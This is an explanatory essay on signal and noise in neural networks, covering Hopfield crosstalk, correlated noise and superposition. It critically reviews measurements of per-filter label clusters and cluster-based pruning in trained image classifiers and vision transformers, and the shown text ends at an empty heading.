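The unit keeps its correct value if the result is positive and flips if it is negative. The first term is the signal, which is practically 1 in a large network. The double sum is the crosstalk. Each of its $(N-1)(P-1)$ products is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and *Long Sequence Hopfield Memory* (2023) uses the fact that they behave like independent coin tosses. The variance of such a sum equals the number of terms, so after division by $N$ the crosstalk has a variance of about $P/N$. The noise is its standard deviation over random draws of the patterns, about $\sqrt{P/N}$.

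With $N=1{,}000$ units and $P=100$ patterns, the noise is $\sqrt{0.1}=0.32$ and the signal-to-noise ratio is 3.2. The crosstalk is a sum of 98,901 products, so its distribution is close to normal, and the probability that it outweighs the signal is 0.0008. If every unit updates once, an average of about 0.8 units out of the 1,000 should end up wrong.

The individual contributions are far less reliable than their sum. Each other unit adds a signal of 0.001 to the field and noise of about 0.01, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1. Half of these contributions push in the right direction, 42 per cent in the wrong one, and 8 per cent are exactly zero. Adding 999 of them multiplies the signal by 999 but the noise only by $\sqrt{999}$, or about 32, which raises the ratio from 0.1 to 3.2.

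When the starting configuration is damaged, the signal falls from 1 to the configuration's overlap $m$ with the target, while the crosstalk noise stays about the same. Dehghani stored 18 patterns in 400 units and flipped 28 per cent of the units in one pattern, which left an overlap of 0.44. The noise is 0.21, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 2.1, and a first round of updates should reduce the errors from 28 to about 1.6 per cent. In the simulation, the network then recovered the pattern completely.

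### Why recall collapses at 0.138 patterns per unit

By this simple estimate, recall should worsen gradually as the number of patterns grows. The expected share of wrong units is 0.36 per cent at $P/N=0.138$ and only 1.3 per cent at $P/N=0.2$. But Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1987), in *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation*, found that states resembling stored patterns disappear abruptly when $P/N$ reaches about 0.14.

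The estimate fails because it describes a single update from a perfect pattern. A unit flips when the other patterns happen to outweigh the target there, so its new value agrees better with those patterns. This strengthens the crosstalk in every other unit's field and causes further flips. According to *Learning About Learning* (2026), Hopfield's own estimate in 1982 was 0.15 patterns per unit, and above 0.138 a single flip can set off an avalanche.

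Amit and colleagues calculated the feedback with the replica method. In Dehghani's notation, $\alpha=P/N$ is the load and the crosstalk has a variance of $\alpha r$ instead of $\alpha$. At zero temperature, the equations are

$$m=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{2\alpha r}}\right),\qquad C=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\alpha r}}\;e^{-m^2/(2\alpha r)},\qquad r=\frac{1}{(1-C)^2},$$

where $\operatorname{erf}(x)$ is the probability that a normal variable lies within $x\sqrt2$ standard deviations of its mean. The quantity $C$ measures how strongly the units respond to a small change in their fields. A disturbance of size 1 causes a further disturbance of size $C$, which causes one of size $C^2$, and the series adds up to $1/(1-C)$.

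With $x=m/\sqrt{2\alpha r}$, the three equations combine into one:

$$\sqrt{2\alpha}=\frac{\operatorname{erf}(x)}{x}-\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\,e^{-x^2}.$$

The right-hand side is zero at $x=0$, rises to a maximum of 0.525 at $x=1.51$ and then falls back towards zero. The equation therefore has no solution with a nonzero overlap when the load exceeds $0.525^2/2=0.138$. At this limit the overlap is still 0.967, so the network goes from almost perfect recall to none as the load passes it.

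| Load $P/N$ | Noise, simple estimate | Wrong units, simple estimate | Noise with feedback | Wrong units with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.32 | 0.08% | 0.32 | 0.10% |
| 0.120 | 0.35 | 0.19% | 0.37 | 0.34% |
| 0.138 (the limit) | 0.37 | 0.36% | 0.45 | 1.6% |

Feedback increases the crosstalk variance by 4 per cent at a load of 0.1 and by 49 per cent at the limit, so the simple estimate is adequate for 100 patterns in 1,000 units but badly wrong for 138.

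Amit and colleagues also simulated finite networks above the limit. The final states kept some overlap with the stored patterns but contained too many errors to be useful. Beyond the limit, the network still has many energy minima, but they no longer identify a stored pattern. Even at lower loads, some minima are mixtures of patterns. The majority vote of three patterns, for instance, has an overlap of 1/2 with each of them and an energy of about $-3N/8$, compared with $-N/2$ for a single pattern. Between loads of 0.05 and 0.138, the recall states are only local minima, and spin-glass states have lower energy. Replica symmetry breaking hardly affects recall, since allowing for it moves the limit from 0.1379 to 0.1382.

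The limit of 0.138 patterns per unit applies only to one storage rule, one type of unit and one definition of success. If every unit of a pattern must be correct, Dehghani's formula gives a limit of about $N/(2\ln N)$ patterns, which is 72 for 1,000 units. *High-Capacity Generalized Hopfield Networks* (2026) lists limits of about 0.07 patterns per unit for units that can point in any direction in a plane and 0.05 for units that can point in any direction in space. Other storage rules can store more, up to the limit of two patterns per unit that Gardner calculated for couplings that need not be symmetric.

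Changing the energy function raises the limit much further. Hopfield's energy equals $-\frac N2\sum_\mu (m^\mu)^2$ apart from a constant, where $m^\mu$ is the overlap with pattern $\mu$. Dmitry Krotov and Hopfield replaced the square with a higher power, which increases the advantage of one large overlap over many small ones. With a cube, a network of 1,000 units can store about 33,000 patterns instead of 100 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.2, but its energy involves about 166 million triples of units instead of about 500,000 pairs.

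An exponential function goes further still. In a version with continuous units, each update replaces the state with a weighted average of the stored patterns, with most of the weight on the closest matches. An attention head makes the same calculation when the stored patterns serve as both the vectors it compares with the input and the vectors it averages. Dehghani cautions that a transformer usually learns two different sets of vectors for these roles and passes its input through a fixed stack of layers instead of repeating one update until the state settles.

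### Adding units whose noise is correlated

The Hopfield calculation is one case of a more general rule for sums. Let $K$ units each contribute a signal $s$ and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ from one trial to the next, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the noise of any two units. The summed signal is $Ks$. The variance of the summed noise consists of $K$ separate variances, each equal to $\sigma^2$, and $K(K-1)$ covariances, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$. The ratio of the sum is therefore

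$$\frac{Ks}{\sqrt{K\sigma^2+K(K-1)\rho\sigma^2}}=\frac{s}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}} .$$

In *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021) give the square of this ratio for a model of neurons that distinguish two stimuli. They credit the model to Ehud Zohary and colleagues in 1994.

If each of 512 units has $s/\sigma=0.1$ and normal noise, a single unit has the right sign 54 per cent of the time. If the noise is independent across units, their sum has a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.3 and the right sign 98.8 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.01 between the noise in each pair of units lowers the ratio to 0.9 and the success rate to 82 per cent, because the 261,632 covariances add $2{,}616\sigma^2$ to the $512\sigma^2$ from the separate variances.

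Adding more units would barely help, because the ratio approaches $(s/\sigma)/\sqrt\rho$ as $K$ grows. That limit is 1 in this example, so even an unlimited number of units gives the right sign only 84 per cent of the time. The benefit of extra units starts to fade at about $1/\rho$ units, here 100. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke regard 0.1 as a typical correlation for neurons in the cortex and retina. At that correlation, if each neuron has a ratio of 1, 100 neurons reach a ratio of 3 and 1,000 reach 3.1. With independent noise, they would reach 10 and 32.

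The average signal and average noise of the units therefore do not determine the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole population. Measuring one unit at a time cannot distinguish the population with a ratio of 2.3 from the one with a ratio of 0.9. A slightly negative correlation raises the ratio because the errors partly cancel. At $\rho=-0.001$, the same 512 units reach 3.2. High joint accuracy from weak units is not by itself evidence of cooperation, since averaging units with independent noise also produces it.

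At the storage limit, where the Hopfield network collapses, feedback raises the variance of a field by 49 per cent. By the formula, if 999 other units contribute to the field, an average correlation of about 0.0005 between their contributions is enough to produce this increase.

A single value of $\rho$ is a simplification, because correlated noise matters only to the extent that it resembles the signal. If a rise in one neuron and a fall in another distinguishes two stimuli, noise that moves both neurons up or down together does little harm. *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* (2022) reports that recordings from living brains show the harmful kind most often. In the model populations of *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (2024), weak correlations reduced the information about the stimulus, but correlations above a threshold increased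 it. The most harmful noise, described in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, looks exactly like a change in the signal. Such noise arises when all the neurons in a population receive input from the same smaller set of noisy sources, and adding neurons cannot average it away.

The ceiling also depends on how the units are combined, so the ceiling for a plain sum need not apply to a trained network with correlated noise. In neural networks built from analogue electronic or optical parts, every unit is noisy, and some of the noise is common to a whole layer. *Noise mitigation strategies in physical feedforward neural networks* (2022) adds a "ghost" unit that receives no input and carries only the layer's noise. Subtracting its output with the right weight removes the shared noise completely but adds independent noise. Training can also help. In *Internal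 noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning* (2025), networks trained with shared additive noise kept almost the same accuracy when the noise was stronger in testing than in training.

Noise from one layer also passes to the next. *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks* (Semenova, Larger and Brunner, 2021) found that the accumulated noise generally stays bounded as layers are added. It does not accumulate at all if the slope of the activation function is below 1, because each unit then shrinks the disturbances it receives.

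### Crosstalk and other kinds of noise

Crosstalk is deterministic once the patterns and couplings are fixed. A Hopfield network at zero temperature that starts from the same configuration and updates its units in the same order makes the same errors every time. "Noise" here refers to variation between units or between random sets of patterns. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke similarly call a neuron's response noisy if it varies between repetitions of one stimulus, even if the cause is deterministic interference from unrelated activity.

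| Kind of noise | What makes it change | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Crosstalk | Different stored patterns or active features | Fewer competing patterns or features, or more units |
| Thermal or hardware noise | Another run on the same input | Lower temperature, better hardware or averaging over runs |
| Sampling noise | A different set or batch of training examples | More examples |
| Noise in the data | New measurements or labels for the same objects | More accurate measurements and labels |

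Thermal noise and crosstalk enter the theory in similar ways. For an ordinary magnet in which all spins interact equally, the magnetisation satisfies $m=\tanh(m/T)$ in suitable units. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase transitions of neural networks*, points out that the corresponding equation for the Hopfield network only adds a normally distributed noise term to the field, which is the crosstalk from the other patterns. Either kind of noise can destroy recall, at $T=1$ when there are only a few patterns and at a load of 0.138 when $T=0$. But thermal noise can be averaged out over time because it differs at every update, while crosstalk cannot.

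Dehghani also warns against equating the model's temperature with noise in the observations or with the random choice of batches in stochastic gradient descent. More training examples reduce sampling noise, but crosstalk remains if the network still has to represent too many things in too few units. An ordinary image classifier gives the same output every time for the same image, so the noise in its signal-to-noise ratio must be some other variation, such as the spread between images.

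### Superposition as crosstalk

Crosstalk also arises in modern networks when a layer represents more features than it has units, even though these networks do not store patterns by Hopfield's rule. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog, and researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of unit outputs. A layer with $m$ units has at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so any additional features must overlap with others. This is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory and the evidence for it.

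Most of the theory uses a toy model that researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. The input is a list of $n$ feature values $x_j$, most of them zero. The network compresses them into $m$ numbers, $h=\sum_j x_jw_j$, where $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and then tries to reconstruct the list. To read feature $i$, it computes

$$w_i\cdot h=\lVert w_i\rVert^2x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j ,$$

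adds a constant called the bias, and applies ReLU to the result. As in the Hopfield field, the first term is the signal and the sum is the crosstalk.

Three features in two dimensions show what the ReLU contributes. If their directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, every pair has an overlap of −1/2. When only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the reconstruction is exact. But when all three features are active with equal strength, the directions cancel and $h=0$, just as when none is active. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once.

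Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, extended the analysis to thousands of features. They approximated the crosstalk by a normal distribution whose variance, relative to a signal that averages 1, is

$$E\,\overline{v^2}\;\frac{r-m}{m(r-1)}\;\approx\;\frac{E\,\overline{v^2}}{m}\quad\text{for } r\gg m ,$$

where $E$ is the number of active features, $\overline{v^2}$ is the mean square of their values and $r$ is the number of features that the network represents at all. The fraction is the smallest average squared overlap that $r$ directions can have in $m$ dimensions. In their experiments the active values lay between 0 and 2, so $\overline{v^2}=4/3$. If a layer with 1,000 units represents 10,000 features and 50 are active, the noise, measured over inputs, is 0.24.

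The variance resembles the Hopfield result $P/N$, but it depends on how many features are active rather than how many the network stores. Increasing the number of features to 100,000 while keeping only 50 active raises the noise only from 0.24 to 0.26. In a Hopfield network, storing ten times as many patterns multiplies the variance by ten, because every stored pattern has a small random overlap with the current state and therefore adds noise.

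Inactive features still have a cost. In the example with 10,000 features, 9,950 readings should be zero, and each contains crosstalk. The ReLU removes the negative ones, and a negative bias removes most of the small positive ones but also weakens the real signals. Guo and colleagues compared the resulting error with the cost of leaving a feature out. An omitted feature adds an error proportional to $E/n$, whatever the width. When all features are represented, the error per feature is proportional to

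$$\frac{E^2}{nm}\log\frac nE .$$

The two losses are comparable when $m$ is within a constant factor of $E\log(n/E)$, which is roughly 265 for 10,000 features with 50 active. Below this width, trained toy networks represented only some of the features and gave the others vectors of almost zero length, even though all features were equally frequent and important. Above it, they represented every feature, and the error fell approximately as $1/m$. The measured critical widths followed the predicted formula.

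The transition also differs from the collapse of Hopfield recall, because the fraction of features represented reaches 1 continuously, whereas Hopfield recall fails in a jump. Hopfield's rule stores every pattern at full strength even when the network is overloaded, so all the patterns become unreadable together. Training the toy network can instead leave some features unrepresented, which limits the crosstalk for the rest. The toy network also computes its output in a single pass, so errors do not return to the units that caused them, and the feedback factor $1/(1-C)^2$ has no counterpart here.

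Guo and colleagues assume that features activate independently, but real features often do not. Shi and colleagues note that features that rarely occur together can point in opposite directions with little interference, while features that often occur together may need more separation or may even help to reconstruct one another. As with noisy units, predicting the outcome requires knowing the correlations as well as the average overlap.

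Applying the theory to a trained language model is harder because nobody knows its features in advance. Researchers must estimate them from the activity of the units, and the estimates depend on the method. Shi and colleagues report that the losses of language models are consistent with the $1/m$ law, but that the mechanism has not been established. A unit can also respond to several features without any crosstalk between them. For example, if two features have perpendicular directions, each aligned with one unit, rotating both by 45 degrees makes each unit respond to both features, but the directions still do not overlap.

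## Signal and noise measured in trained image classifiers

Theorists can calculate the signal and the crosstalk in every field of a Hopfield network because Hopfield's storage rule gives the couplings explicitly. No such rule exists for the weights of a trained image classifier, so researchers have to measure both quantities. Ido Kanter's group at Bar-Ilan University in Israel has done this since 2023 by isolating one filter at a time and recording how strongly it drives each output unit. The group describes its approach as inspired by statistical mechanics because the approach explains a whole network through the behaviour of its small components. It assigns the network no energy or temperature, so only the measurements support the group's explanation.

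### The fields produced by a single filter

Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2023), in *The mechanism underlying successful deep learning*, introduced the method with VGG-16, a network design from 2014, and the ten labels of CIFAR-10. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, which consist of filters, and three further layers in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before. The procedure has five steps:

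1. Train the whole network in the usual way.
2. Freeze the first $m$ layers and set the later ones aside.
3. Connect the outputs of layer $m$ directly to ten new output units, one for each label, and train only the new weights.
4. Set all the new weights to zero except those that come from one filter.
5. Present the 10,000 test images and, for every pair of labels $i$ and $j$, average the output field of unit $j$ over the 1,000 images whose correct label is $i$.

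The result is a 10 × 10 matrix of average fields for each filter. Tzach and colleagues divided each matrix by its largest entry, then set entries above 0.3 to 1 and the rest to 0. A cluster is a set of labels whose entries with themselves and one another are all 1. If "cat", "dog" and "deer" form a cluster, images of any of the three produce a high average field on the output units of all three. A 1 outside the clusters, such as one from truck images producing a high average field on the "cat" unit, counts as a noise element.

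The third step also shows how much each layer contributes to the accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly.

| Layer | Filters | Accuracy | Noise elements per filter | Clusters per filter | Labels per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 0.725 | 19.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 128 | 0.852 | 18.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 256 | 0.931 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 512 | 0.94 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
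| 13 | 512 | 0.94 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

In layer 13 every filter favours a single cluster, and two thirds of these clusters contain exactly three labels. The number of noise elements falls from layer to layer. Both findings hold for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.6.

### Counting clusters in the last convolutional layer

Tzach and colleagues explain the accuracy of VGG-16 by counting the clusters in layer 13. That layer has 512 filters, each with a cluster of about three of the ten labels. All labels appear about equally often, so each lies in about $512\times3/10\approx150$ clusters.

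Suppose the network receives an image of a cat, and let 1 be the typical field that a filter produces on each label in its cluster. The 150 filters with "cat" in their clusters give the correct output unit a total field of 150. Each of these filters also contributes to the two other labels in its cluster. These 300 contributions are spread over nine wrong labels, so each wrong label receives a field of about 33. If noise is defined as the average field on a wrong label, the signal-to-noise ratio is 150/33, or about 4.5.

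Negative fields raise the ratio a little further. Any given wrong label lies outside the cluster in 117 of the 150 filters, where the average field is slightly below zero. An average of −0.03 would reduce that label's total from 33 to 30 and bring the ratio to 5. Tzach and colleagues put the final ratio above 5. The other 362 filters matter little, because images of labels outside a filter's cluster produce fields about a hundred times weaker.

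The number of filters cancels out of this calculation. With $Q$ labels and $c$ labels per cluster, the signal-to-noise ratio before negative fields are included is $(Q-1)/(c-1)$, which equals 9/2 whether the layer has 500 filters or 50,000. In a Hopfield network, adding units raises the ratio, as it does in any sum of units with independent noise. This calculation therefore cannot explain what a classifier gains from having hundreds of filters.

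Tzach and colleagues also removed about 150 of the 512 filters at random, and the accuracy stayed at about 0.94. A network trained with only about 350 filters in that layer was equally accurate, and reducing the number towards 120 lowered accuracy only slightly. They point out that ten labels form only 120 different triplets, so 350 filters can still cover all labels evenly. The cluster counts are consistent with this, since about 109 clusters per label remain, each wrong label collects about 24, and the ratio of the two is still 4.5.

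But random removal ignores the clusters, so its success shows only that the layer has more filters than it needs, as any theory in which filters duplicate one another's work would predict. Removing 30 per cent of the filters according to their clusters, with no loss of accuracy, would therefore not be evidence for the method. Removing the filters whose clusters contain one chosen label would be a sharper test. Tzach and colleagues write that silencing a large fraction of such filters substantially lowers the accuracy, but they give no figures.

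### From three labels to a thousand

Meir, Tzach and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning*, extended the measurements to between 3 and 1,000 labels and to EfficientNet-B0, a newer and much deeper network. They also turned the count into general formulas. For a layer with $F$ filters, $k$ clusters per filter, $c$ labels per cluster and $n$ noise elements per filter,

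$$\text{signal}=\frac{Fkc}{Q},\qquad \text{internal noise}=\frac{c-1}{Q-1}\times\text{signal},\qquad \text{external noise}=\frac{nF}{Q^2}.$$

The 33 in the earlier count is internal noise. That count left out the noise elements, which produce the external noise. For layer 13 of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the signal is 147, the internal noise is 31 and the external noise is 8, so the ratio of signal to total noise is 3.8.

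Applied to the published averages for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels, the formulas give these ratios for VGG-16:

| Layer | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ratio | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 noise elements | CIFAR-100 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.725 | 1.3 | 0.352 | 988 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.852 | 1.4 | 0.439 | 552 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 0.931 | 2.7 | 0.577 | 118 | 5.8 |
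| 10 | 0.94 | 7.0 | 0.752 | 16 | 24 |
| 13 | 0.94 | 3.8 | 0.745 | 277 | 3.6 |

Accuracy and the signal-to-noise ratio rise together up to layer 10, and Meir and colleagues regard the falling noise as the mechanism behind successful deep learning. (They give an external noise of about 29 for layer 4 on CIFAR-100, but their formula gives 7 for that layer's 128 filters. The larger figure appears to assume 512 filters.) From layer 10 to layer 13, the ratio falls by almost half on CIFAR-10 and to about a seventh of its layer-10 value on CIFAR-100, while accuracy barely changes. Meir and colleagues consider the last three layers redundant because filters in layer 10 already cover these small images entirely. This explains why accuracy stops rising, but not why it barely changes when the ratio drops so much.

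The ratio also does not reflect how difficult the task is. In layer 10 it is higher for 100 labels than for ten, although the accuracy is much lower. With more labels, the formulas spread the noise over more wrong output units, so each one receives less. But a classifier makes an error if any wrong unit has a higher output than the correct one, and with 100 labels there are 99 wrong units.

Accuracy rises with the signal-to-noise ratio in some comparisons between networks but not in others. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer version of VGG has an accuracy of 0.92 and a ratio of 3.3, while a version of VGG-16 with modified pooling (the merging of neighbouring outputs) has about 0.955 and 4.8. The standard VGG-16 lies between them on both measures. On CIFAR-100, EfficientNet-B0 is much more accurate than VGG-16, with 0.867 against 0.752, but its ratio is only 9 against 24. Meir and colleagues acknowledge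 that a higher ratio need not mean higher accuracy when network designs differ, and suggest that EfficientNet-B0's larger signal explains its higher accuracy.

The experiment with 1,000 labels used EfficientNet-B0 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so each filter's matrix had a million entries. Noise elements fell from about 50,000 in the first stage of the network to about 1,060 in the last, as accuracy rose from 0.02 to 0.75. Stage 3 was an exception, with only half as many noise elements as stage 4 despite a lower accuracy. It has 24 filters, and about 500 of the 1,000 labels appeared in none of its clusters. VGG-16 trained on three labels had almost no noise elements in layer 13, and nearly all of its clusters contained one label.

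The error grew approximately linearly with the number of labels. For EfficientNet-B0 on subsets of CIFAR-100, it rose from 1.4 per cent with ten labels to 13.3 per cent with all 100, or about 0.13 percentage points per added label. This linear trend is an empirical finding that the formulas for signal and noise do not predict.

### Units and heads in vision transformers

A vision transformer treats positions in an image roughly as a language model treats words in a sentence. In *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi*, Koresh, Gross and colleagues (2025) studied a compact vision transformer with seven blocks and an accuracy of 0.809 on CIFAR-100. Each block has 256 units, 64 in each of its four attention heads. Koresh and colleagues followed the same five steps, but isolated single units instead of filters.

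The ratio rose from 1.7 after the first block to 3.3 after the seventh, while the accuracy rose from 0.46 to 0.81. Between blocks 3 and 6, though, the accuracy climbed from 0.67 to 0.80 while the ratio rose only from 2.1 to 2.3. Most of the increase in the ratio came in the last block, which added only 0.014 to the accuracy. The result was stable for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4, but at much higher thresholds the ratio no longer rose steadily through the blocks.

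Koresh and colleagues tested whether different heads specialize in different labels by counting how often each label appeared in the clusters of each head's units. They assigned a label to a head if its count there was at least twice its count in any other head. In the last block, 74 of the 100 labels met this criterion, and the four heads received 23, 15, 15 and 21 of them. The network's accuracy averaged 0.82 on these labels and 0.78 on the rest. Koresh and colleagues call this division of labels between heads spontaneous symmetry breaking, a concept from the physics of phase transitions. The result was similar for a second image collection, with 102 kinds of flower, where 68 labels met the criterion in the last block and only 7 in the fourth.

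CIFAR-100 sorts its labels into 20 groups of five related kinds. The 23 labels of the first head included two complete groups, whereas 25 labels drawn at random contain an average of only 0.015 complete groups. The division therefore follows similarities between the labels. It is less clear whether the division also depends on the boundaries between heads. Dividing the same 256 units into four random sets of 64 and repeating the count would help to settle this.

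In *Low-latency vision transformers via large-scale multi-head attention*, Gross, Halevi and colleagues (2025) silenced whole heads instead of single units. With four heads in the last block, the average head had 36.5 clusters, nearly all of a single label, and 12.5 noise elements among 10,000 entries. They then varied the number of heads in that block and retrained the network each time.

| Heads in last block | Units per head | Noise elements per head | Ratio | Accuracy of the network |
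|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 12.5 | 277 | 0.809 |
| 8 | 32 | 11.1 | 247 | 0.806 |
| 16 | 16 | 55.3 | 31 | 0.810 |
| 32 | 8 | 139.3 | 11 | 0.807 |

The signal-to-noise ratio fell by a factor of 26, but the accuracy did not change. Gross and colleagues suggest that the larger number of heads offsets the added noise, but the ratio already sums the signal and noise of all heads. Their paper also lists a ratio of 14.8 for the four-head network, apparently because it gives the noise there as 0.1 instead of 0.005.

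These results make it hard to explain accuracy by the signal-to-noise ratio. The ratio is about 3 for the units of the last block and 277 for its heads, although the two measurements are taken at slightly different points in the block. Gross and colleagues add that with many heads, the labels that different heads recognise overlap, and classification no longer relies on symmetry breaking between heads.

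### Pruning by clusters

Pruning permanently removes weights or units from a trained network to save memory and computation. If a filter contributes only to the labels in its clusters, its other connections should be dispensable. Kanter's group has tested this prediction, the method's most useful, on several networks.

Meir and colleagues began with the weights between layer 10 of VGG-16 and the 100 output units for CIFAR-100. They kept a weight only if the output unit's label belonged to one of the filter's clusters, which removed about 194,000 of the 204,800 weights. A few more passes through the training data restored the accuracy to 0.752.

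Tzach, Meir and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance*, extended the rule to connections between two layers of filters, keeping a connection only if the two filters shared at least one label. In the upper layers, where the average filter has two to five of the 100 labels in its clusters, about 90 per cent of pairs share none. They applied the rule to VGG-11, a shortened VGG-16, and removed 50 per cent of the connections between layers 5 and 6, rising to 95 per cent at the output. Accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.758 and returned to 0.76 after brief retraining. The number of arithmetic operations fell by about 31 per cent.

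The table collects the main results on CIFAR-100. Most of the accuracies after pruning include some retraining.

| Network | Pruned connections | Share removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after pruning by clusters | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Layer 10 to output | 95% | 0.752 | 0.752 | – |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Last stage to output | 96% | 0.867 | 0.873 | – |
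| VGG-11 | Layer 5 to output | 50–95% per layer | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61–0.68 |
| VGG-16 | Between two fully connected layers | 99% | 0.75 | 0.75 | – |
| Vision transformer | Last block to output | 94% | 0.809 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Vision transformer | Four layers inside the last block | about 80% | 0.809 | 0.809 | – |

The random controls make this the strongest evidence for the method. In VGG-11, random removal at the same rates reduced accuracy to 0.01, which is chance level for 100 labels. Retraining raised it to 0.61 when the researchers had removed whole connections between filters, and to 0.68 when they had removed individual weights. Random removal also weakens the total input to each filter, which may account for part of the initial drop, so the accuracies after retraining are the fairer comparison. Networks pruned by clusters are still clearly more accurate there, which shows that the labels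 a filter responds to help predict which of its connections matter.

The published controls remove connections at random, so they do not show that the clusters are the best guide to pruning, or the only one. Many pruning methods remove the weights of smallest magnitude, and a fair comparison would run one of these and the cluster-based method on the same network at the same pruning rate. Connections between filters that respond to different labels may also be weak, in which case a rule based on magnitude would remove many of the same connections.

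Another experiment in the 2025 pruning study raises doubts about how much the measured clusters matter. Tzach and colleagues assigned each filter an arbitrary set of labels before training, removed the connections between filters that shared no label, and then trained the pruned network. It reached 0.757, almost the same as the full network. The removal rates were mostly lower, between 23 and 55 per cent, except at the output, where 93 per cent of connections were removed. The network evidently adapted to the imposed connections. Training a network with equally sparse random connections from the start would test whether the assigned labels made any difference.

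Tzach and colleagues call permanent pruning "quenched". They call dropout, which switches off a new random selection of units at each training step, "annealed". These terms match the distinction between frozen and changing disorder in magnets. But in pruning by clusters the connections are chosen deliberately, and the method uses no calculation from the theory of disordered magnets.

### How much the new output layer contributes

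The clusters describe the frozen filters together with a new output layer that was not part of the original network. In layer 13 of VGG-16 it is possible to separate the two contributions exactly. After pooling, each filter there supplies one number $a$ per image, and ReLU ensures that this number is never negative. The new output units have no biases, so the filter gives unit $j$ the field $a\,w_j$, where $w_j$ is the new weight. The matrix of average fields is then

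$$M_{ij}=\bar a_i\,w_j ,$$

where $\bar a_i$ is the filter's average output for images of label $i$. The rows reflect the frozen network and the columns reflect the new layer.

Two of the reported findings follow largely from this formula. Tzach and colleagues found that a single filter in layer 13 selects the same label for every image, and they write that this seems to prevent high accuracy. Multiplying every $w_j$ by a positive number $a$ does not change which product $a\,w_j$ is largest, so the selected label cannot vary with the image.

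The formula also makes it hard for a filter in layer 13 to have more than one cluster, because any two clusters must have noise between them. If labels $i$ and $j$ belong to different clusters, both $M_{ii}$ and $M_{jj}$ exceed 0.3. Since $M_{ij}M_{ji}=M_{ii}M_{jj}$, at least one of $M_{ij}$ and $M_{ji}$ must also exceed 0.3, and it counts as noise. In layer 10, where each filter supplies four numbers per image instead of one, the average filter has 3.2 clusters.

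The remaining finding about the frozen network is that a typical filter in layer 13 responds strongly to about three of the ten labels, which can be measured without a new output layer. That layer adds the agreement between rows and columns. Training should produce this agreement, because a filter that responds to cats is useful evidence for "cat". Applying the same procedure to an untrained network would show how much of the pattern appears without any learning in the filters, but the group's papers do not report this control.

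The clusters also depend on an arbitrary constant added to the weights. Suppose a filter responds equally to three labels and to no others, with new weights of 1 for those three and 0 for the other seven. It has one cluster and no noise elements. Adding 1 to all ten weights raises every output field by the same amount for any given image, so no prediction changes. After normalisation, however, the weights are 1 and 0.5, all of them pass the threshold, and the filter has 21 noise elements. The ratio also depends on such constants. If every output field rises by 100, the ratio of 150 to 33 becomes 250 to 133, or 1.9, and the accuracy stays the same.

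### What averages hide

The noise in the Hopfield calculation is a standard deviation, which gives the probability that crosstalk outweighs the signal, whereas the noise in the 150-to-33 count is an average. If every image produced the average fields, VGG-16 would never make a mistake. It mislabels 6 per cent of the test images, so its errors must come from images whose fields differ from the average.

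The network prefers the correct label $i$ of an image $x$ to a rival label $j$ when the gap $h_i(x)-h_j(x)$ between their output fields is positive. Suppose there is only one rival and the gap is normally distributed over images with a mean of 117, the difference between 150 and 33. The network then errs on 6 per cent of images if the standard deviation is 75, but on 0.2 per cent if it is 40. The ratio of 150 to 33, about 4.5, is the same in both cases. As with any sum of noisy units, the standard deviation also depends on correlations between the filters, which cannot be measured one filter at a time.

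Tzach and colleagues acknowledge that the fields for a particular input can differ significantly from their averages, but argue that a large number of filters typically compensates for this. That may be true, but it is the step in their argument that most needs evidence, and counting clusters does not provide it. Meir and colleagues also acknowledge that a high signal-to-noise ratio does not guarantee high accuracy, particularly when there are many labels.

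The 2023 study's comparison of training and test images shows the gap in the argument most directly. With a new output layer on layer 7, VGG-16 correctly labels 99.9 per cent of its training images and 93.1 per cent of test images. Yet Tzach and colleagues measured almost identical cluster sizes and noise levels in layer 13 for the two sets. They conclude that these statistics cannot simply account for a training error of zero. By the same reasoning, they do not explain why the network mislabels some test images.

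Gross and colleagues did measure variation between images in another experiment, where they added the output fields of several complete networks. Four vision transformers of the same design, trained from different random weights, had an accuracy of about 0.809 individually and 0.822 together. For four networks of different designs, accuracy rose from an average of 0.813 to 0.851. Any two networks of different designs were both right or both wrong on about 87 per cent of images, compared with 88.5 per cent for two of the same design. The figure would be 69 per cent if their errors were unrelated. Adding networks helps more when their errors are less correlated, and this experiment can show that effect because it compares the networks' results on individual images.

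### Independent tests

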